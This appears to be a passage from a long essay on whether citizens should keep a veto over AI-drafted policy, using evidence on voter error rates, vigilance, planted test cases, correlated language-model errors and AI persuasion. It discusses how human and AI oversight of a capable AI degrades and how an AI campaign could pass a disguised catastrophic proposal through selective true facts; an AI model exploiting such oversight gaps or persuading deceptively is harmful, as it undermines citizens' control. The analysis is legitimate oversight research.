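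Jason Brennan goes further in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, arguing that people have a right that anyone with political power over them use it competently. He concludes that restricting the vote to competent citizens would be less unjust than universal suffrage and would probably produce more just outcomes. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians compares voting to driving. In the past, states excluded people from political power for bad reasons, but the post suggests there might be good reasons too, just as a state may keep incompetent drivers off the road because of the risk to others.

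A false rejection harms people who did not choose it. When an American town voted against fluoridation in 1955, the children whose teeth decayed had no vote, and neither they nor the parents who had voted in favour gained anything from the town's exercise of authority that obviously made up for the harm. The comparison with a homeowner that opens the case for authority is therefore weaker than it looks, because a homeowner who refuses a good extension mostly harms himself, while an electorate that refuses a good policy always harms others.

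Most people accept that adults may make their own mistakes, with exceptions for those who are not competent to decide, such as young children. Estlund, who defends democracy, asks whether a similar exception could justify giving more power to people who judge policy better. He notes that such an exception may be especially plausible in politics because political decisions affect others so much.

In Estlund's version of the exception, a gap in competence probably isn't enough to justify overruling someone, since nobody may overrule a fairly competent adult just because they would choose even better. The person must also fall below some minimum level of competence. In the running example, citizens judge about 80% of proposals correctly when the AI is right 99% of the time. If 80% is above the minimum, the AI's improvement from 90% to 99% gives it no new right to overrule them. If the minimum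 rises with the harm that a decision can do to others, the improvement might give it that right. Estlund does not say what the minimum is, and he argues only that democrats need an answer to the challenge.

### Replies to the instrumentalist

Defenders of equal say answer that people disagree about what counts as a good result, so somebody has to settle the disagreement, and knowing more does not by itself give anyone the right to do so. Philosophers call the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. The political theorist Valentini makes this reply conditional, arguing that justice itself demands democracy where reasonable disagreement about justice is deep, but that democracy is valuable only for its results, if at all, where there is little such disagreement.

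For a citizen veto, K would then differ between proposals. It would be large for a law on assisted dying and close to zero for a technical change to bridge inspections, where people want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. It would also be small for catastrophes, since almost nobody favours them, so the insurance argument has to justify the veto there mostly on its own.

Rost calls the appeal to better outcomes the strongest case for AI governance but argues that it leads to a regress, because people need an independent way to tell whether the outcomes are good. If the AI understands better than anyone else how measures of those outcomes relate to what they are meant to capture, only the AI can judge whether the measures are adequate. This objection is serious for a superintelligent system and for policies whose effects are hard to see, but weaker for outcomes such as tooth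 decay, which dentists can count.

Some other objections to AI rule depend on what the AI is like. Revel and Pénigaud argued in 2025 that language models cannot be held accountable, partly because they give plausible reasons for whatever a user asks and have no single consistent voice. Better models could weaken that argument. Revel and Pénigaud also worry about blind deference, and better models strengthen that worry, because citizens who think an AI is wiser than they are have less reason to believe they may refuse its advice.

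Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, looks for an objection to AI rule that would hold however much the AI improved. He argues that the most popular objections to rule by the more competent do not apply when the ruler is an AI. His remaining objection is that a people would lack adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. For example, a country that votes to end a cruel practice has achieved something that it would not have achieved if an AI had ordered the change.

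A veto preserves some of that opportunity. Wrongly rejecting good policy is part of it, because an achievement means little if failure was impossible. But approving a text that an AI wrote is a modest achievement, so Donahue's argument supports letting citizens propose and amend laws more than it supports the veto.

### Whether defenders would accept a price

If K is finite, a large enough loss can outweigh it. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 would avert a catastrophe costing 10,000 units, that no proposal would cause a catastrophe, and that citizens reject 20% of good proposals, including those that would avert catastrophes. Citizens would then lose another 0.2 units per proposal on average, and K would have to exceed 0.4 to justify the veto. If proposals that avert catastrophes were ten times as common, K would have to exceed 2.2, which is more than twice the value of a good policy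 for every vote.

Defenders could refuse to weigh the veto's gains and losses and treat it as a right that no gain can override, but few seem to. Estlund writes that an absolute requirement of democracy "probably does not appeal to many theorists", and asks how much weight a weaker requirement could have against an alternative that did far better. Lechterman considers the idea that people would feel alienated from a world whose laws did not come from their own agency. He finds it unclear how much this matters, and thinks many people might give up that agency for dramatic reductions in injustice.

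Rost comes closest to refusing any trade-off. In his framework, an arrangement that fails to protect people from domination is inadequate whatever its other merits. But he admits that existing institutions that people tolerate, such as central banks, don't fully meet all his conditions. Revel and Pénigaud accept that good outcomes matter "to some extent" for legitimacy without saying to what extent. None of these writers says how much worse outcomes could get before they outweighed the veto's independent value. The figures for K therefore show how large that value would need to be, but nobody has shown whether it is that large.

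Citizens could decide for themselves how much good policy to give up for the veto's protection. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, which Lechterman reports, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. Those answers are poor evidence about the veto, because people who would replace politicians may still want to vote on laws. A better test would be a referendum on suspending the veto for a particular class of proposals, with a right to restore it by petition. Citizens who voted for that would keep virtual control and give up almost nothing on routine policy, but restoring the veto would come too late if a catastrophic proposal had already passed.

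## Whether citizens' error rates stay the same as bad proposals become rare

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that citizens' error rates stay the same whether the AI is right 60% or 99% of the time. This assumption simplifies the arithmetic but is unlikely to be true. In some experiments, people overlook a larger share of bad cases once these become rare. In others, they start to treat borderline cases as bad. Among voters, the first tendency would lower both r and d, and the second would raise both.

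### Missed rare targets

Airport screeners seldom see a gun in a bag, and fewer than one mammogram in a hundred shows a tumour. Psychologists imitate this kind of work by asking people to search a long series of images for a target and varying how many contain one. As targets become rare, the share that people miss can rise from 10% to 30–40%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compares how people search when about half of the images contain a target with how they search when few do. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, meaning how well people told images with a target from images without one, but it shifted their threshold by 1.80 standard deviations towards answering that there was no target (Hedges' g = −1.80).

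Those standard deviations describe how much people differ from one another, so they can't go straight into the bell-curve model of citizens' judgements, but miss rates can. If sensitivity stays the same, missing 30–40% of targets instead of 10% means the threshold has moved by 0.76 to 1.03 standard deviations of the evidence.

The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80. Small studies in the pool reported larger shifts than big ones, which suggests that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the rest lacked the necessary data. In most of the experiments, rare targets appeared in 2–5% of images, and few experiments went below 1%. If an AI is right 99% of the time, 1% of its proposals would be bad, and catastrophic ones might be a hundred times rarer still. The shift grew as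 targets became rarer across the tested range, but nobody can be sure that it keeps growing beyond that range.

The shift is sensible up to a point, since the best threshold for judging a case bad rises as bad cases become rare. But someone who responds only to how often bad cases occur will ignore how much harm one could do. Professional experience doesn't seem to fix this, since the pooled studies show no reliable difference between novices and working radiologists or security officers.

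### Stretched categories

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found a shift in the other direction. One of its seven studies is unusually similar to a citizen veto. In it, 84 Harvard students acted as a review board for proposed scientific experiments. Each student approved or rejected 240 proposals, each one or two sentences long.

Levari and colleagues sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical using earlier scores from a separate group of raters. One ethical proposal was to ask participants to list the cities they would most like to visit. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that supposedly relieves itching but in fact causes it. For half of the students, a third of the proposals came from each category throughout. For the others, the share of unethical proposals began to fall after 96 proposals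 and ended at about 4%.

Students who saw a constant mix of proposals judged the ambiguous ones the same way at the end as at the start. Students who saw fewer and fewer unethical proposals rejected more of the ambiguous ones by the end, because these had come to look bad to them. Their ability to recognise clearly ethical and clearly unethical proposals hadn't changed.

The same thing happened in a simpler task, where people began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rare. They did so even when they were warned that blue dots would become rarer, asked to be consistent, or paid for consistency. Levari and colleagues tried these remedies only with dots, but the results give little reason to think that telling citizens how accurate the AI has become would keep their standards steady. When the experimenters made blue dots more common instead, people called fewer dots blue. An electorate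 that behaved like this would grow more tolerant of doubtful proposals if the AI got worse, when it should become stricter.

Stretching a category may not always be a mistake. Levari and colleagues point out that shoppers are right to accept speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, whereas a radiologist shouldn't change what counts as a tumour. Whether a proposal beats the status quo doesn't depend on the AI's other proposals, so rejecting a mediocre improvement counts as a false rejection. But citizens who have seen many excellent proposals may reject a mediocre one because they expect the AI to offer something better. Rejection is their only way to ask for a better proposal, and it may be a good way if the AI redrafts quickly.

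### What feedback changes

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021, *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*) tested whether the two findings differ because of what people learn about their own mistakes. Online participants judged whether dots were blue, and after 200 dots the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10%. Each participant did the task twice, once being told the correct answer after each response and once without this feedback. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more dots blue when they didn't. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results.

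Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people know about their own answers. Without feedback, a person knows only how often she has answered "blue". When blue dots become rare, she notices that she is saying "blue" less often, suspects that she has become too strict, and starts to call doubtful dots blue. With feedback, she sees her errors. Since most dots are now purple, most of her errors are purple dots that she called blue, so she says "blue" less often.

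Feedback probably isn't the whole explanation. People who had just done the task with feedback kept their cautious habits when it stopped, and in the experiment with shapes they didn't stretch the category at all. Fingerprint examiners missed rare matches when they received feedback and showed neither effect when they didn't. Caruso and colleagues describe similar results for spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells. In the pooled search experiments, feedback after every answer enlarged the shift by 0.97 standard deviations. Summaries after a block of answers made no reliable difference, though all the evidence on summaries comes from one publication.

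The type of task may also matter. Most experiments in which people miss rare targets ask them to search a cluttered picture, while most in which people stretch their categories ask them to classify one thing at a time. Voting on a bill involves both tasks, because somebody has to search a 300-page bill for the harmful clause and then every voter has to judge whether the whole bill is acceptable. Citizens could therefore become more likely both to miss a dangerous clause and to reject harmless bills that sound dubious. That would be a loss of sensitivity, which neither line of research measures. Almost all of the evidence also comes from visual tasks. The review-board study is the main exception, but its participants were students whose decisions had no consequences.

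### What citizens find out after a vote

Citizens with a veto would be in a position that neither set of experiments reproduces. If they accept a proposal, it takes effect and they eventually see some results. If they reject it, they never learn how it would have turned out. With the running example's error rates and 99% accuracy, 1,000 proposals would give citizens the following record:

- They accept 792 good proposals and see them work.
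- They accept 3 bad ones and see them fail.
- They veto 205, of which 198 were good, and learn nothing about any of them.

The only mistakes voters can see are therefore bad proposals they approved, although they wrongly reject good proposals 66 times as often. In the laboratory, people became more lenient after being told repeatedly that they had raised a false alarm. Voters are never told this, which is a reason to expect their standards to stay strict or become stricter. On the other hand, seeing 792 successes and 3 failures would teach voters that failure is rare and make them more lenient. The outcome may depend on how much attention the three failures get.

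Voters can sometimes check a rejected policy against results elsewhere. A town that voted against fluoridation could compare its children's teeth with those in a neighboring town that fluoridated its water. This works for policies that many places decide separately, but a national electorate would have to compare itself with other countries that had similar AI proposals and different voters.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, analyses a single supervisor with the same blind spot. A machine repeatedly advises her whether to act, for instance by taking a biopsy, and she weighs its advice against her own judgement. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts, since without a biopsy there is no result. Even if she draws the correct conclusion from everything she sees, she may never learn whether the machine is better than she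 is. She may overrule a better machine indefinitely or end up trusting a worse one. Constant overruling can therefore look like prejudice against machines when the cause is missing evidence, according to ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*.

De Véricourt and Gurkan's proofs give less support than they seem to for the idea that citizens will keep vetoing good proposals because nothing corrects them. They prove that a supervisor can doubt a better machine forever only where cases that call for action are rare. For a veto, acting means adopting a proposal, so the equivalent is an AI whose proposals are mostly bad. Where cases that call for action are common, as good proposals would be at 99% accuracy, the supervisor eventually recognises a better machine, and the remaining danger is that she comes to trust a worse one. Citizens could take a very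 long time to recognise a better AI at the Swiss pace of about ten votes a year, especially since they would see results much later than the supervisor in the model does.

Applying these experiments and models to a mass vote is an inference, since nobody seems to have followed an electorate while the proposals it judged steadily improved. A majority could be steadier than its members only if their standards drifted in different directions, but voters would all be reacting to the same record. Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have two people search the same images, and in some experiments they tended to miss the same targets.

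A shared drift could also affect a majority much more than any one voter. When 1,001 independent voters each approve 60% of good proposals and 45% of bad ones, the majority stops more than 999 of every 1,000 bad proposals. If a run of good results raised every voter's threshold for rejecting a proposal by a quarter of a standard deviation, about a third of the smallest shift implied by the miss rates above, each voter would approve 69% of good proposals and 55% of bad ones. The majority would then stop fewer than one bad proposal in 1,000. Requiring 62% approval would restore almost all of the lost protection, but the government would have to notice the drift first. Real electorates would probably change more gradually because their members already share many mistakes.

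### The effect on the value of the veto

Suppose that the AI is right 99% of the time and that citizens' sensitivity stays at its original level, so that only their threshold moves. If they become lenient enough to reject only 5% of good proposals, they catch about 39% of bad ones. If they become strict enough to reject 35% of good proposals, they catch about 84%. These shifts are illustrative. The lenient one moves the threshold by 0.80 standard deviations, which is near the lower end of the range from the search experiments, and the strict one moves it by 0.46. (In a pilot study by Lyu and colleagues, the stretching effect was likewise about half as large as the missing effect.)

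The last two columns assume that catastrophic proposals cause a loss of 10,000 units and look like other bad proposals. The second assumption may not hold if someone disguises them.

| Citizens' threshold at 99% accuracy | Good proposals vetoed (r) | Bad proposals vetoed (d) | V with no catastrophes | V with one catastrophe in 10,000 | Catastrophe rate above which the veto is worth keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
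| Unchanged | 20% | 70% | −0.18 | +0.52 | 1 in 38,000 |
| More lenient | 5% | 39% | −0.04 | +0.35 | 1 in 94,000 |
| Stricter | 35% | 84% | −0.33 | +0.51 | 1 in 25,000 |

Leniency greatly weakens the critics' case. If no proposals are catastrophic, it reduces the veto's loss from 0.18 to 0.04 units per proposal and raises break-even accuracy from 87.5% to 94%. Strictness nearly doubles the loss and lowers break-even accuracy to about 83%. The critics' case could therefore hold for a strict electorate but not for a lenient one judging the same proposals.

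When one proposal in 10,000 is catastrophic, a stricter threshold hardly lowers V. The best threshold rejects a quarter of good proposals, so rejecting 35% is only slightly too many. A lenient threshold lowers V by 0.17, because the chance of stopping the catastrophic proposal falls from 70% to 39%.

A veto can still be worth keeping at a lower rate of catastrophe when citizens are lenient than when they are strict, because lenient citizens reject so little good policy that the veto only has to stop a disaster very occasionally. But it also protects them much less. Leniency is better than the original error rates only if fewer than about one proposal in 22,000 is catastrophic.

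Leniency would also be hard to detect. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) notes that institutions respond only to the errors they find. If the AI were 99% accurate, citizens who grew lenient would veto about four bad proposals for every 1,000 it made, instead of seven, and a government that counted those vetoes might conclude that the AI had improved.

### The cost of vigilance

These figures assume that citizens catch the same share of bad proposals as those become rarer, but citizens may then have less reason to study proposals carefully. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI gets better, an employer must pay a person more to check its work with the same vigilance, and may end up preferring a less reliable AI because it keeps the checker attentive.

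Suppose an employer pays checkers a bonus for every correct result. A checker who submits the AI's answer without checking it loses the bonus only when the AI is wrong. If the AI errs once in ten cases, careful checking can earn an extra bonus at most once in ten cases. If it errs once in a hundred, the bonus has to be ten times as large to make the same effort worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any scheme that depends only on how accurate the results are, the pay needed to motivate careful checking grows without limit as the AI's errors vanish. Random spot checks don't solve this problem, and neither does paying checkers for agreeing with one another.

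Voters aren't paid for accuracy, and one ballot hardly ever decides a referendum, so they read proposals for other reasons, such as duty, curiosity or a stake in the outcome. The result therefore applies to them only loosely. Still, as the share of good proposals rises from 60% to 99%, the chance that a voter who spends an evening reading a proposal will find a good reason to reject it falls from at most 40% to at most 1%. The same decline would affect the journalists, parties and associations that do much of the reading on voters' behalf and depend on finding problems.

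Society as a whole might still have good reason to stay vigilant. If one proposal in 10,000 is catastrophic, the expected loss from bad proposals is about one unit per proposal, even when voters are 99% accurate. But almost all of that loss comes from a kind of proposal that most voters will never see, so they will conclude from experience that careful reading is a waste of time.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. Participants also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Citizens who behaved this way with a veto would examine proposals less carefully and still overrule the AI. If their sensitivity halved while they still vetoed 20% of good proposals, they would veto only 44% of bad ones.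 With one catastrophe in 10,000, V would fall from +0.52 to +0.25, a bigger drop than leniency alone would cause.

Whether people withdraw too much effort depends on what they believe about the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a person who divides limited time between projects that she works on with an AI. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves their joint results. If she overrates it, she cuts her effort too far, and over some range a better AI makes the joint results worse. Correcting her belief removes the problem. Citizens could in principle receive an honest accuracy figure for the AI's proposals, but an overall figure of 99% would give them reason to relax about the few proposals that matter most.

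Skill can decline along with effort. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer 2026) calculates what share of cases professionals must work through themselves to stay able to catch an AI's errors. The share rises as the AI improves, because people who otherwise just approve its output learn only when it fails. In the paper's illustrative figures for radiology, people must work on 92% of cases themselves if the AI fails 10% of the time. With the same parameters and a 1% failure rate, the share would be about 99%. Citizens can't draft nearly all of their country's policy to stay in practice, so on this model their judgement would decline whatever the government did. The model assumes that people learn nothing when the AI is right, which seems too pessimistic for voters, who also learn about policy from work, school and the news.

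A cap on the number of proposals is a partial remedy. Naito argues that reviewers fall behind when their work grows by a fixed percentage each year and their capacity grows only by a fixed amount. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays overload by only about 2.6 years, so it is better to limit what enters review. His examples are patent offices and scientific journals, where anyone may submit. A government that runs its own drafting system could impose such a limit much more easily, but it would lose good policies that the AI would otherwise have proposed. A cap gives citizens more time for each proposal but does not make bad ones more frequent, so the incentive problem remains.

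### Planted test cases

Yin and colleagues propose adding bad cases deliberately. In their scheme, the employer picks a small share of tasks at random, makes the AI give a wrong answer on them, and pays a bonus to checkers who correct it. The checkers don't know which tasks these are. In the simplest version of the model, their effort depends only on the share of planted tasks and the value of the bonus, so the employer can keep them vigilant at a finite cost however accurate the AI becomes.

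Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. It inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of travellers' bags and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain.

Two sets of experiments disagree on how well this works:

- Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with a known target to the 250 real ones raised the share of real targets that students found, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. That looks like a gain in sensitivity.
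- Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, simulated breast screening. They compared a single reader who also saw many planted targets with the Australian practice of having two people read each image. In the more realistic of their two experiments, the single reader found more targets and also raised more false alarms, so sensitivity was about the same. They did not recommend a clinical trial.

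Part of the disagreement may come from the different comparisons. Becker and colleagues compared planted cases with doing nothing, whereas Chen and Howe compared them with using a second reader, which took the same amount of work. Chen and Howe also had only 14 first readers. Their participants knew that many targets were fake and why, but still changed their behaviour, so planted cases don't seem to depend on deceiving people.

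Becker and colleagues found a more serious limit in further experiments. When students searched for two different letters, planted cases helped mainly with the letter those cases contained. The benefit seems to come more from people's sense of how common that target is than from the feedback itself. A government that planted proposals with hidden tax loopholes would make voters better at spotting loopholes, but would do little to help them spot a kind of disaster that nobody had thought to imitate.

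Planting known cases could still counteract either drift, because both begin when bad cases become rare. Lyu and colleagues suggest that frequent known cases with feedback might keep people's standards from drifting in either direction. If an electorate had grown lenient, returning to the original error rates would add 0.17 units per proposal if one in 10,000 were catastrophic, but lose 0.14 if none were. If it had grown strict, the same return would add 0.15 with no catastrophes and almost nothing with one in 10,000. Planting is therefore risky in a lenient electorate, where it helps only if more than about one proposal in 22,000 is catastrophic, and fairly safe in a strict one.

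If citizens vote on ten real proposals a year and 1% of those are bad, adding one planted bad proposal a year would raise the share of bad proposals on the ballot from 1% to about 10%, the frequency in Becker and colleagues' displays before they added any planted targets. One extra vote a year is a modest burden, but planting proposals on a ballot raises problems that planting images in a luggage scanner doesn't. Someone must be able to say with confidence that the planted proposal is bad, which is easy for a picture of a gun but contentious for a law. The government would have to cancel any planted proposal that passed and tell the majority that it had voted for something harmful. Campaigners could also claim that a real proposal they disliked was a fake. Officials could avoid these problems by testing a random sample of citizens away from the ballot, but this would only measure the public's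 vigilance, without making the rest of the electorate more vigilant.

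## Whether citizens would recognise a catastrophic proposal

The insurance case requires e·D·C to exceed r·B, so it depends on D, the share of catastrophic proposals that citizens would reject. Nobody has measured D. A plan to abolish elections would alarm people who never notice a bad parking law, and cases like this would make D higher than d, the share of ordinary bad proposals that citizens would reject. But a proposal can be catastrophic because of a flaw that nobody sees, and voters would then be no more likely to reject it than a good proposal.

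### Disguised catastrophes

Call a catastrophic proposal disguised if it looks exactly like a good one to voters. Nobody has to intend the disguise. A rule that moves every hospital to the same software supplier might look like a sensible saving until the supplier fails. Citizens reject disguised catastrophes only as often as they reject good proposals, at the rate r. If a share s of catastrophes is disguised and the rest look like ordinary bad proposals, then:

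D = (1 − s)·d + s·r

The table uses the running example's error rates, with an AI that is right 99% of the time and a catastrophic loss of 10,000 units.

| Share of catastrophes that are disguised (s) | D | Catastrophe rate above which the veto is worth keeping | V with one catastrophe in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 1 in 38,000 | +0.52 |
| Half | 45% | 1 in 24,000 | +0.27 |
| Nine in ten | 25% | 1 in 14,000 | +0.07 |
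| All | 20% | 1 in 11,000 | +0.02 |

When nine in ten catastrophic proposals are disguised, citizens stop a quarter of all catastrophic proposals, and nearly three-quarters of those successes are due to luck. When all are disguised, the veto blocks catastrophes at random. Leaving ordinary bad proposals aside, the insurance condition is then e·r·C > r·B. The r cancels, leaving e·C > B, so random blocking helps only if the average proposal is harmful.

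D can even be lower than r if catastrophic proposals look better than good ones, perhaps because they promise more. If citizens rejected 20% of good proposals but only 5% of catastrophic ones, the laws that passed would be about a fifth more likely to be catastrophic than the AI's drafts.

Blatant catastrophes raise D, the share of catastrophic proposals on the ballot that citizens reject. If citizens stopped 99% of blatant catastrophes and 20% of disguised ones, and the two were equally common, D would be about 60%. But the AI's developers, its automatic checks and the ministers in charge are most likely to remove blatant catastrophes before a vote. Suppose citizens stop 70% of blatant catastrophes and 20% of disguised ones, half of 100 catastrophic drafts are disguised, and earlier checks remove nine in ten of the others. Then 55 drafts reach the ballot, 50 of them disguised, and D falls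 from 45% to about 25%. Better screening may therefore make citizens look worse at spotting catastrophes. The country is safer overall, since about 41 catastrophes become law instead of 55, but the veto adds less than it would have without the checks.

### Large electorates and shared evidence

Millions of voters may recognise a disguised catastrophic proposal more reliably than any one of them could, but only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. This condition comes from the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 and which explains why a majority of independent voters can be much more reliable than its members. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong.

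A disguised catastrophe puts voters in that position. The 1,001 independent voters who each approve 60% of good proposals would also approve 60% of disguised catastrophes, and their majority would pass nearly all of both. For such an electorate r is close to zero and d is close to 1, so D is about 1 − s. With nine in ten catastrophes disguised, these voters would stop only 10%, compared with 25% in the running example. Their V would still be higher, about +0.12 instead of +0.07, because the voters in the running example stop disguised catastrophes only by rejecting a fifth of everything that looks good.

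Independence usually fails too, because voters learn about a proposal from the same sources. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have argued that adding voters who share their evidence brings the majority closer to what that evidence suggests, which may be false. Suppose an official summary points the right way for 90% of proposals and each voter reads it correctly 60% of the time. A single voter is then right 58% of the time. A majority of 1,001 voters is right 90% of the time, and increasing the number to ten million doesn't improve that. Only a better summary or a second source of evidence would.

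Some voters have evidence of their own. A nurse may know that the hospitals' only supplier is unreliable, and a farmer may know that a field floods. But if 2% of voters see a fatal flaw and the rest see a good proposal, the proposal will survive a majority vote unless the 2% convince enough others before polling day. D therefore depends heavily on whether warnings spread, and a campaign in which AI produces much of the messaging could help or hinder that.

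### AI advisers with the same blind spots

*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that voters who can't read a long bill can increasingly ask a chatbot about it. The paper also reports research finding that small choices about how to measure agreement substantially changed the recommendations of Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) considers whether public chatbots such as Google's Gemini could help people choose the party closest to their views. Since the US Department of Transportation planned to use Gemini, one model could easily end up both drafting a rule and advising the public on it.

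Using a different company's model may not help much. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 language models on multiple-choice questions, measuring how often two models gave the same answers beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Among models from different developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Models grading other models' answers also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One grading model rated a small model from its own family above a more capable one from another company.

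Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found correlated errors across more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Similarly, an AI adviser to citizens with a veto could approve a catastrophic proposal because it would have made the same mistake.

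Those results don't transfer exactly to yes-or-no votes. Two advisers who are both wrong on such a vote always agree, so what matters is whether they are wrong on the same proposals. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Spiro asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 yes-or-no events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for human forecasters. By the standard formula, averaging any number of advisers whose errors correlate at 0.77 is no better than averaging 1.3 independent ones. At the human correlations, the limit is between 3 and 10.

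Some of that correlation would exist between any good forecasters, because a surprising event makes them all wrong together. The human figures also come from other research, and the three models are old. Newer models still share mistakes, though. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. As with the nurse and the farmer, the majority outvoted a correct minority on about 14% of the questions.

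A small group of voters who follow a mistaken adviser could be enough to pass a catastrophic proposal. Suppose 45% of voters would approve it on their own judgement, so a large electorate would reject it. If more than about 9% of voters instead follow an adviser that misses the flaw and recommends a yes, the proposal passes. If only 30% of the others would approve it, about 29% of voters would have to follow the adviser for it to pass.

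Citizens may share the AI's blind spots even if they never consult it, since models learn from what people write. Spiro compared average errors in five subject areas and found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release closely resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87), though five data points are only weak evidence. He found no clear sign that forecasters later moved towards the models' mistakes. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, and it involved experienced forecasters, who are probably less likely than most voters to defer to a chatbot.

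AI advisers can also make the opposite mistake. In another paper called *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested five models that reviewed another AI's restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either was correct or broke one of the customer's requirements. When it broke one, the evidence always included a customer review that exposed the flaw. The researchers varied the account of how the first AI had checked its work, from no account to a long step-by-step report that could include a false claim to have verified the broken requirement.

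The reviewers caught nearly all the flawed recommendations whatever the account claimed, but they wrongly rejected 39% of the correct ones when they saw no account and 60% when they saw the most detailed one. The worst reviewer's rate of wrongful rejection rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Anthropic models changed much less. The customer reviews in these tests left out the restaurant's name, and including it cut the odds of a wrongful rejection by about two-thirds.

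If citizens used such reviewers, publishing more of the drafting AI's reasoning could raise r but change D little. In the study, the most detailed accounts reduced missed flaws by about 1.4 percentage points and raised wrongful rejections by 21 points. If one proposal in 10,000 were catastrophic, that would save about 0.014 units per proposal and lose about 0.21. But the study didn't test concealed flaws, and Chen and colleagues think a fuller account might help reviewers find subtle errors, which matter most when catastrophes are disguised.

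### AI persuasion

Citizens who initially oppose a catastrophic proposal might change their minds during the campaign. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with a language model that tried to change their views. They estimate that the most persuasive setup would move opinions by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at first. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but 29.7% of the claims in the most persuasive setups were inaccurate.

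The models seemed able to persuade people without the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. A campaign for a disguised catastrophic proposal might therefore succeed by supplying many true facts in its favour and leaving out the one that matters, which would give fact-checkers little to correct.

Altman argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that AI will transform referendum campaigns by tailoring messages to each voter. These experiments give that argument little support, since information about the individual added only about 0.4 points to the effect. His warning that citizens who read a simple AI summary may believe they understand a law when they don't is more convincing.

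The human campaigners who might warn voters now face a more persuasive opponent in AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters who chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the position they were assigned, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader.

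Suppose 60% of voters oppose a catastrophic proposal. At the AI's rate of conversion, the proposal would pass if about a third of the opponents had one such conversation shortly before the vote. This is an upper estimate, because the participants were paid to talk, whereas most voters may not want a long political argument with a chatbot, and people's views in a real campaign may be harder to change. The effect also fades. In the 2025 experiments, a little over a third of it remained after a month.

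Persuasion would not necessarily make citizens worse at telling good proposals from catastrophic ones. If the AI argued equally well for everything it proposed, voters would become more lenient towards all its proposals, and both r and D would fall. Sensitivity would fall only if persuasion helped bad proposals more than good ones, which the experiments didn't test. It could rise if people who had spotted a real flaw used AI to explain it.

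In the 2026 experiments, an AI limited to the debaters' message length and writing speed was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Limiting the length and speed of automated campaign messages might remove most of the AI's advantage over human campaigners, although governments would struggle to enforce this on private chatbots. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also smaller among people who knew more about an issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

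### Votes that gave rulers more power

Referendums on rulers' powers are the closest thing to a real test of D. A leader who escapes term limits or takes control of the courts can do lasting harm, and usually presents the change as a reform. Most of these changes fall far short of a catastrophe as defined here, and approving one isn't always a mistake, because some voters want a stronger leader.

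*The constitutional referendum in historical perspective*, by Elkins and Hudson, has the broadest count, covering 644 national votes on constitutions and amendments up to 2016. Voters approved 168 of 179 new constitutions (94%) and 277 of 451 amendments (61%). These figures include harmless and useful changes, so, like the Swiss record, they can't show how many rejections were right.

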